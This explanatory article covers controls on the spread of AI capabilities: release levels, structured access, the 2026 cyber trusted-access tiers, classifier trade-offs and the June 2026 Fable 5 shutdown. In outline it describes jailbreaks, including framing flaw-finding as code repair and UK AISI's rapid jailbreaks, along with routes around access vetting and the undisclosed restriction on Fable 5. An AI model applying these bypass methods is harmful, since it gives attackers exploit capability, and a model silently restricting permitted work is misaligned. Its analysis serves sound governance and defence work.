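# Controls on the Spread of AI Capabilities to Other Users, Deployments and Copies

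## What it means for an AI capability to spread

Controls on the spread of AI capabilities are measures that developers and governments use to limit who, or what, can use a particular ability of an AI model. The companies that train the most capable models mostly offer them as online services, though some publish them for anyone to download. Much of what these models can do is harmless no matter who uses it, but some abilities can be used to cause harm. For example, a model that can find an unknown flaw in an operating system is as useful to someone who wants to break into that system as it is to the people who maintain it. Developers therefore check accounts, filter requests, hold back some releases and guard the files that contain the model. How well each measure works depends on what is spreading and by which route.

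### The basic terms

A *capability* is a task that a model can do with good prompting and suitable tools, whether or not its safeguards normally allow it. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish capabilities, which are the problems a model can solve in the real world, from performance, which can be measured directly, for example by the model's error on test data. Performance rises steadily as training improves, but capabilities may appear abruptly, which makes them harder to predict.

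For example, the company Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model it announced in April 2026, to attack software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. They attributed this ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the team repeated the experiment.

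Such a model is stored as a very large collection of numbers, called *model weights*, which hold what the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model and alter it. A *deployment* is one way of making the model available, with its own users, tools and safeguards. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could start repairing important software before comparable models became common.

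A *running copy* is one instance of a model, and one set of weights can run as many copies as the hardware allows. An *agent* is a model that takes actions through tools over many steps, sometimes handing tasks to other agents. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment and gave Mythos Preview a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. The model worked as an agent, reading the code, running the program and testing possible flaws. Many copies ran in parallel on different files, and a final agent checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. Testers at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also saw the model carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks on its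 own, after they instructed it to and gave it network access.

A *safeguard* is anything that keeps people from using a capability, such as refusals the developer has trained into the model, filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and account checks. Of these, only the refusals are stored in the weights. The others are part of the deployment, so a copy of the weights does not include them.

### What counts as proliferation

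*Proliferation* is an increase in the number of people, systems or models able to use a given capability, and it is counted separately for each capability. Suppose a developer gives a million new users access to a model, with a filter that blocks requests to write exploits. The capability to write ordinary code has proliferated, but the capability to write exploits has reached only users who know a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards.

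Using a capability takes more than permission. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release, meaning whether a component is available and to whom, from access, which also depends on resources, usability and utility. Someone who downloads a set of weights but has no machine that can run them does not add to the number of people who can use the capability until they find one. Ease of use can increase that number by giving non-specialists a skill that used to require a specialist. For example, engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that would let them run code on a remote machine, and in the morning had a complete, working exploit.

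Other writers use "proliferation" more broadly. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, uses it for a shift towards models that are smaller, easier to hide and augment, trained on distributed hardware, and open to download. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list measures for "limiting proliferation" that include security for weights and algorithmic secrets, limits on open release, models that resist further training, and *structured access*, which lets people use a model through a service the developer controls. Counting the people, systems and models that have a capability is narrower than Kembery's usage, but each measure on Barnett and colleagues' list can be tested by whether it lowers that count.

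Misuse is what someone does with a capability, and misuse and proliferation can each happen without the other. The Anthropic engineers gained a new ability and harmed nobody. A vetted security professional who uses long-standing access to rob a bank misuses the capability without passing it to anyone.

Adoption is spread that the developer wants. It is counted the same way as unwanted spread, so each software team that gains access to Mythos Preview for repair work adds one to the count. Carlini and colleagues observe that the improvements that make the model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them. Controls therefore have to separate wanted from unwanted spread by person, purpose or setting rather than by capability.

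Independent invention happens when another developer reaches the same capability without using anything from the first developer, such as its weights or outputs. The capability becomes more common worldwide, but none of the first developer's controls could have prevented this.

### Six routes out of one model

A capability can spread by six routes from a model that already has it. Spread is *reversible* if the developer can later act on its own to reduce the number of users, systems or models that have the capability.

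| Route | What happens | Who must act | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users | More people can use the capability in an existing deployment | The developer, by widening access; an account holder who shares a login; a user who finds a jailbreak | Yes, by closing accounts, repairing the safeguard or shutting the deployment |
| Less protected deployments | The same model runs somewhere with weaker safeguards | The developer, or a company that offers the model on its own platform | Yes, while the developer still controls the weights |
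| Agents and running copies | An agent passes tasks, tools or logins to other agents, or more copies start work | The user or operator, or the agent itself | Usually, if the copies run on servers the developer controls |
| Fine-tuned versions | *Fine-tuning*, further training that changes the weights, removes safeguards or adds skills | Anyone who has the weights or can use a fine-tuning service | Yes on the developer's own service; no on downloaded weights |
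| Models trained on outputs | Another model acquires some of the capability from the first one's answers (*distillation*) | Another developer, by collecting the answers and training on them | No; the developer can cut off further collection but cannot undo the training |
| Copies of the weights | Another party obtains the weights themselves | The developer, by publishing them; an insider or intruder, by taking them | No |

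In every row, someone other than the developer can act, so a careful release decision cannot control the spread by itself. One route can also lead to another. When Anthropic launched a later model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, it explained that it screens for distillation because a rival could acquire near-frontier capabilities that way and then release them without appropriate safeguards. A capability that spread this way would move from a service the developer can switch off to files that nobody can recall.

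A developer can switch off a service within hours, as Anthropic did that same month. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US government order to suspend access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for every customer. The software developer Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute; it got its last reply just before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59. Withdrawal therefore took under five hours. It was also reversible, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* dates the return of customer access to 1 July. But withdrawal could not remove anything that customers had already saved, such as a finished exploit or a store of answers for training another model.

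### From fully closed to fully open

Developers choose among more options than "open" and "closed". Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sets out six levels:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer, or outside one group within it, can use the system. Google's image generator Imagen was an example.
- Gradual or *staged release*: the developer widens access step by step and uses the time between steps to study harms and watch for malicious use. OpenAI brought out its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.
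- Hosted access: people use the model on the developer's servers through a simple interface, as with ChatGPT.
- Access through an application programming interface (API): customers' own programs can call the model and, in some cases, fine-tune it.
- Downloadable: people can take the weights away, though the developer may keep back other components such as the training data.
- Fully open: the developer publishes every component, as the BigScience research community did with its language model BLOOM.

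At each level, the developer can admit everyone or only people it has selected. Trusted access programmes, which now give vetted users capabilities withheld from the public, are one form of selective access.

Downloadable models are now usually called *open weights*. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer that term to "open source" because outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch without the training data and code. Outsiders can still modify the model, which is what matters for proliferation.

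The scope for outside research grows gradually along Solaiman's gradient, but reversibility stays fairly high up to API access and then drops sharply. Up to that level, the weights stay on servers the developer controls or has contracted for, and every request passes through those servers. According to Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the developer monitor use, limit its rate, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and retire the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. The new holder can fine-tune it, build it into an agent and upload the altered version for others, who can do the same. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button" and that developers often cannot enforce the licence terms meant to prevent misuse.

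Even refusals trained into a model's weights, which are copied along with them, offer limited protection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled them. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments, including malicious fine-tuning, of open-weight models. Developers have to look for mistakes before releasing the weights because they cannot correct them afterwards.

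Staged release and gating can each apply to both hosted models and downloadable weights. A developer can cancel the next stage of a release but cannot take back weights it has already published. Weights can also leak ahead of schedule. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Gating works best where the developer hosts the model and can end a user's access. Solaiman considers it unreliable for downloads because an approved researcher can send the files to a colleague, though it still creates some barrier.

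### Three hard cases

A developer can serve the same weights with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable, the public version. Both versions have the capability to write exploits, since safeguards don't change the capability itself, only how many people can use it. Approved Mythos users can use it, as can any Fable users who get past the safeguards. Releasing a safeguarded version to the public is therefore not proliferation of exploit-writing as long as the safeguards hold. A broad jailbreak, once public, could make the capability available to a great many more account holders in a day, and Anthropic thinks it likely that someone will eventually find jailbreaks of that breadth.

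A new prompt or tool can bring out an ability that a model already had. Carlini and colleagues describe how Mythos Preview turned flaws into exploits without human intervention when it used scaffolds, which are software that organises a model's steps and tools. The weights were the same with and without the scaffold. On the definition used here, the model already had the capability, and proliferation happens as people learn how to bring it out. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise treats the frontier as moving with tools, permissions and operating environments. This reasoning does not extend to a model that only launches a ready-made attack program, because the model has not shown that it can write one and the capability belongs to the tool.

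A developer's tests before release therefore give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only once a model is widely available, including to malicious users. If someone finds a technique that brings out such a capability, the developer of a hosted model can add a filter, but once weights have been downloaded, everyone who holds a copy and hears of the technique gains the ability. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, raises the possibility that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

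In the last case, a weaker model's successor reaches the same ability independently. The capability has proliferated because more people can now use it, but it did not spread by any of the six routes, and the first developer has nothing to reverse. Pilz and colleagues call the cause the *access effect*, meaning that a given level of performance costs less to train as hardware and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Toner concludes that a fixed level of capability becomes steadily harder to withhold, even if the most advanced models remain expensive. Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones run from several months in the *Singapore Consensus* to about a year in the *International AI Safety Report*.

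Outsiders can find it hard to tell independent invention from distillation, because a developer that trained on a rival's outputs has little reason to announce it. How much a control achieves also depends on what other models can already do. In the June dispute Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the answer, said that the level of skill in the government's demonstration was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, switching off Fable 5 barely changed the number of people able to find those flaws, since most of its users could turn to another service right away.

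## Limiting who can use a model

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer in June 2026 in order to exclude some of them. Developers normally try to decide user by user who can use a model, which they can do as long as it runs only on servers they control. This arrangement is called structured access, and OpenAI moved towards it with its early language models. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages, publishing the weights of a larger version each time, so it gave up control of each version on release. In 2020 it kept the weights of GPT-3 and let customers use the model only through an API. Toh and Jain credit Toby Shevlane with setting out the general idea in 2022.

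### What happens to a request

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, dated 5 November 2026, introduced a restricted model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Suppose an engineer at an approved company wants to use it to look for flaws in the company's own software. The engineer's program sends a request to OpenAI's servers with an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer. According to OpenAI, the key must belong to a project for which the customer has turned on the right level of access, and the request must come from an internet address on an approved list. The customer also needs separate approval for this model. OpenAI warns approved users that its systems may still block, slow or reroute a request that looks risky, and that the model may decline to help.

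The engineer never receives the weights, but can keep the answers, forward them or collect them to train another model.

The account check keeps out anyone without a working login, but it can only test facts the developer has already established. When the June order on foreign nationals arrived, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A login also doesn't show what its owner intends to do.

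Developers can limit how much each account uses the model, which slows down anyone who needs a large number of runs. The limit does less against an attacker who needs only one good result. Carlini and colleagues' thousand runs on OpenBSD produced several dozen findings. If those were spread evenly across the runs, a user limited to a hundred runs could still have expected a few.

Logs let the developer look back at what an account did. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company by default keeps 30 days of data from its Mythos models for safety monitoring. Its programme for security professionals also requires that people be able to review automated flags. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support such review, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to customers with an exemption from data retention. Anthropic therefore has less data on these customers to look back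 at. Some misuse is hard to recognise even in a complete log. In a penetration test, someone attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and the requests can look the same as those for an unauthorised attack.

Finally, the developer can withdraw access. This blocks further requests from the account, but the person behind it may be able to open another, so withdrawal does little unless the developer checks who is applying.

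### The trusted access programmes of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both built trusted access programmes for cybersecurity in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April Anthropic was giving about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was adding tiers to a programme that gave more powerful tools to users who passed stricter verification.

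Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview so that they would have a head start. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic launched the programme on 7 April with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

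This is staged release applied to a hosted model, and the case for it depends on how early users spend the extra time. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This figure doesn't show how many were fixed, and a flaw remains usable until someone writes a fix and people install it. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, bringing the total to roughly 200, and required each new member to meet its security requirements.

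In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the top tier of a wider scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which had previously offered a single level of access to Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. OpenAI had reorganised its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in August under the name Daybreak. The table shows both schemes as they stood in late November and early December 2026, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and information from OpenAI.

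| Tier | Who may apply | What the company asks for | What approval adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Proof of identity or business registration, a description of the security work, multi-factor login | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a suspected flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | As above, plus evidence of professional testing work, company-controlled devices and background checks | Penetration testing and exploit development |
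| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids | As above, plus an in-depth review together with the US government | Testing of critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments, and individuals aged 18 or over | Identity, intended use and, from individuals, a hardware security key | Fewer refusals on some general models, including GPT-6 Sol |
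| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | The organisation's security capabilities and planned work | The specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | A security set-up that OpenAI has verified | GPT-6 Cyber |

All three Anthropic tiers include Mythos 5.2, so access to models of this class widened greatly between April and December. In April, access was limited to about 50 organisations. By December, an individual bug bounty hunter, who finds flaws for rewards, could apply with a paid account and a passport, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two days. That person could do less with the model than a Glasswing member, because exploit development requires Red Team Access. Anthropic allows up to 75 users per organisation at that tier and 25 at the Specialized tier. If an organisation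 using Anthropic's own developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until its number of users is back within the limit.

Applicants who pass the identity check can still be refused. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities to another use, and whether an applicant's government could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI is more open to governments themselves, and has promised Daybreak Blue to every verified government body at half the standard price.

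Daybreak is also the larger programme by the two companies' own figures. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that thousands of people were using it by September, in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including some in defence and law enforcement. Few of them have the strongest model, GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that it would go at first to a small number of approved customers.

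How much more an approved user can do with a model depends heavily on the tier of approval. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was available only to Daybreak Red users, completed 95.0% of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, so Blue made almost no difference for this kind of work. OpenAI had removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue users, but the model itself was still trained to refuse.

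Those percentages measure how often a model complies, not how skilled it is. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits. But GPT-5.6 Sol did better in the standard setting on a harder benchmark, which required a full exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine. Much of what Daybreak Red added was therefore permission to use a capability the general model already had.

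OpenAI has since changed the division between Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue does not reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so users need Red to get fewer refusals on them.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it removes organisations that serve outside customers without permission. Individual Daybreak users can lose their approval if they switch off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying hardware key. According to OpenAI, they must then verify their identity again and are not guaranteed to regain access. Access also ends when a developer retires a model, as OpenAI will do with the API version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 1 February 2027.

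Users approved for security work are still subject to the safeguards on biology. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, through which researchers can apply for the biology capabilities of Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI restricts its own biology model, GPT-Rosalind. Mythos 5.2 may be only slightly ahead of other models in biology. Anthropic reports that it scored 85.1% on a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, while Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Vetting Mythos users would achieve little in biology if the safeguards on Opus were weak.

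### How people get past the checks

More people get access than are vetted. Anthropic verifies an organisation and the person who applies on its behalf, and the organisation's administrators then decide who else gets access. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval covers every user in the organisation, and Defense Access has no default limit on the number of users. At the two higher tiers, however, organisations may add only members of the team named in their application, and must attest that they carry out background checks. An attestation is the organisation's own word, but Anthropic can enforce some requirements directly. For example, a workspace in its developer console stays inactive until its settings comply.

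*Shared and stolen logins.* An API key works for whoever holds it, including a thief or a former employee who saved a copy. Anthropic limits how long a stolen key works by requiring Defense Access users to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys at that tier. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key whose contents can't be copied to another device, so a passkey saved on a phone does not count. This makes it much harder to steal a login remotely, but does little to stop a user from signing in and letting a colleague take over the keyboard. For GPT-6 Cyber, the list of approved internet addresses hinders a thief working from elsewhere, but not someone already inside the customer's network.

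*Contractors.* Many companies pay outside firms to test their security, and a contractor with a client's login could keep using it on other jobs. Anthropic tells these companies to have the testing firm apply for its own access. The firm then needs a second approval before it can use the model on clients' systems. Under what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model, and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. These rules link each job to a vetted firm, but they depend on clients and contractors following them.

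*False identities.* Individuals who apply to Anthropic must show a physical identity document, and the company may also ask for a live selfie. For organisations, it prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as a public register of certified testers, and it usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. Checks like these make a false application harder, but they cannot screen out a real professional with a clean record who means to misuse the model, or a front company whose owners are prepared to wait a year and hire qualified staff.

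The checks can also go wrong on the developer's side. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for individual Daybreak Blue users, removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. OpenAI apologised in its notice but did not say how many accounts were affected or whether it had approved people it should have refused. One advantage of structured access is that OpenAI could correct the vetting mistake afterwards.

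A reseller needs only one working account, through which it passes its customers' requests. The developer sees a single busy user who has already passed an identity check. Both companies forbid resale. OpenAI bars Daybreak users from reselling access, relaying other people's requests or building the model into a product for outsiders, except through a separate partner programme. The developer still has to notice a breach, perhaps from an unusual volume of requests or from targets unrelated to the customer's business.

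Attackers use resold access to AI models. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold model access. The agency judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It also judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The use of resold access suggests that some attackers think it is worth having even though cheap open models are available. It is not evidence that anyone broke into a trusted access programme, because access resold from an ordinary account gives the buyer a model with its public safeguards still on.

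Another way to limit these leaks is to give people the results of a model's work without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. Anthropic's product Claude Security runs a Mythos model in the background. The customer chooses a body of code, and the product returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs. A stolen login to such a product is less useful than a stolen login to the model, since the thief cannot ask for an exploit. But a list of flaws is still useful to an attacker. Anthropic intends the product for code that its customers own, but if a customer could scan a widely used open-source library, the results would point to weaknesses in every system that relies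 on it.

### Who gets left out

Every check that keeps out impostors also burdens honest applicants, and large organisations can handle that burden more easily. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), selective access has created a new centre of power in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now their position also depends on whether an AI developer lets them use its best models. Companies without approval have to use models that refuse many of their requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

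Anthropic's requirements for Red Team Access partly support the objection. A company with its own testing team must supply the cybersecurity section of its annual report, a recognised security certificate, or evidence that it has paid outsiders to find flaws for at least a year. Operators of critical infrastructure can point to their legal security duties instead. A small company with one excellent tester may have none of these. Small testing firms have an easier route. They need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. Neither company lets a researcher working alone apply for the tiers that cover exploit development, though OpenAI has made some exceptions. OpenAI also does not offer Daybreak in every region.

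Developers have responded mainly with funding. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidise access to Daybreak, which it wanted defenders to use within six months. It gave priority to water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software. It also began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies, to train staff who would otherwise have access to a model but know little about how to use it. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software.

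Subsidies help defenders who cannot pay, but only if they pass the vetting. OpenAI warns on its form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, that registering interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

The developers serve defenders better when those defenders need software repaired more than they need a model. Both companies are putting their restricted models into security products that smaller organisations already buy, and OpenAI counted more than 35 such products and services in September. OpenAI also runs a scheme called Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits, in which experts use its models on open-source projects and check the results before passing them to the maintainers. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the scheme has covered 65 projects, identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches. Maintainers have accepted 458 patches, which is about two-thirds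 of those produced but only about one for every four issues identified. Maintainers in the scheme can benefit without being vetted, but it offers nothing comparable to independent researchers who want to study new kinds of attack.

Outside bodies could make some of the decisions about access. Toh and Jain propose that independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the tiers and the evidence that each requires. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large projects like Glasswing, and the US government already helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest tier. Below that tier, each company makes its own decisions, and applicants have few ways to contest them. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check or give details of the checks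 behind the result.

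## Giving different users different versions of one model

An applicant whom Anthropic turns down for Mythos 5.2 can still use Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic launched its first such pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government forced both offline after a report that researchers had got past Fable's safeguards.

### How one set of weights serves several products

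Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so they are the same in every deployment of those weights and are a poor way to treat users differently. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, kept its refusals when OpenAI removed the filters around it for Daybreak Blue users. A developer that wants to let some users do more has to rely mostly on controls outside the weights, such as filters, or train a second version that refuses less.

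Most of the difference between Fable and Mythos comes from *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they judge harmful. Checking answers can catch a dangerous reply to an innocent-looking question. The developer can switch a classifier on for one deployment and off for another, and can retrain it without changing the main model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company updates a classifier. Staff write rules for what to allow and what to block, ask experts to comment on them, produce training examples from them, retrain the classifier and check that it still catches harmful requests.

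Developers can also withhold tools. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview an isolated computing environment. In a chat product without one, the same model would have to reason from the source code alone. Withholding tools works only in products that the developer runs entirely, because an API customer can build the missing tool and connect it.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model can answer instead. At launch, Anthropic sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, along with suspected distillation attempts, to Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user each time. Honest users flagged by mistake still get an answer. Attackers get only what Opus 4.8 would have given them anyway, so the classifiers only have to restrict access to the extra ability Fable 5 has over Opus 4.8.

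Anthropic planned three versions of one model using these methods. Fable 5 had all the classifiers. Mythos 5, for members of Project Glasswing, had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. A third version, for selected biologists, would have the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but keep the cybersecurity ones.

Users may not know which version they have. Fable 5 also limited its help with developing frontier language models, and at first users were not told. Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic. According to Fortune (2026), the company later apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the restriction visible.

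### Why an accurate classifier blocks so many harmless requests

In an example with invented numbers, a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 (one in 100,000) are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
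| All requests | 100,098 | 9,899,902 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier blocks about 99 harmful requests and misses about one, but it also blocks about 100,000 harmless requests. Although it is right 99% of the time about both kinds, only about one blocked request in a thousand is harmful, because harmful requests are so rare. A single flag is therefore weak evidence against an account, and if a developer closed accounts after one flag, most of them would belong to honest customers.

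A classifier usually gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Suppose a lower threshold raised the share of harmful requests caught to 99.9% and the share of harmless requests blocked to 3%. The service would miss one harmful request every ten days instead of one a day, but block about 300,000 harmless requests a day.

Anthropic made a similar choice with what it calls a "safety margin". It says it deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

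The margin also helps against people who search for gaps. If each rewording of a harmful request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 versions would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a long run of blocked requests is easy to spot in the logs, but persistence still helps an attacker. With a wide margin, a prompt that only just fools the classifier is likely to unlock something harmless.

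After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
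| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Block a large fraction, as part of the safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Finding flaws appears in two rows, divided by what other companies' models can do. This division is hard to apply to a request because people may not know how hard a flaw is to find until the model has found it. It also shifts whenever another developer releases a better model.

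At launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm. The figure is not directly comparable with the 1% in the example, because a session can contain many requests. An average also doesn't show which users are most affected. According to a report on longform.social, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found in early testing that Fable 5 passed routine incident response and forensics work to Opus 4.8.

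Tests before the launch give some idea of how well the classifiers worked. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on offensive security tasks with flagged requests blocked, and the model made no progress, though nobody was trying to evade the safeguards. An outside partner then tried 30 published jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, and none worked. Testers in a bug bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

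UK AISI's testers came closer, finding a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extending it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic called this progress towards a universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recounts this, citing Anthropic's documentation for the model. In April, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

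### From launch to shutdown

A week before the launch, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could use the framework to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The section on new models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

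Anthropic released Fable 5 with most of those 60 days remaining. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable's safeguards that week. Its researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports her finding that Fable refused to review code for security problems but produced patches when the researchers presented the task as repair. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. An attacker could use the same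 process to locate flaws, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on an unrelated call with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. An Anthropic source said that at about 1 pm on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department's letter followed late that afternoon.

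The letter required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to any user abroad or to any foreign national, including its own employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States because giving them controlled technology there can legally count as exporting it to their home country, which is known as a *deemed export*.

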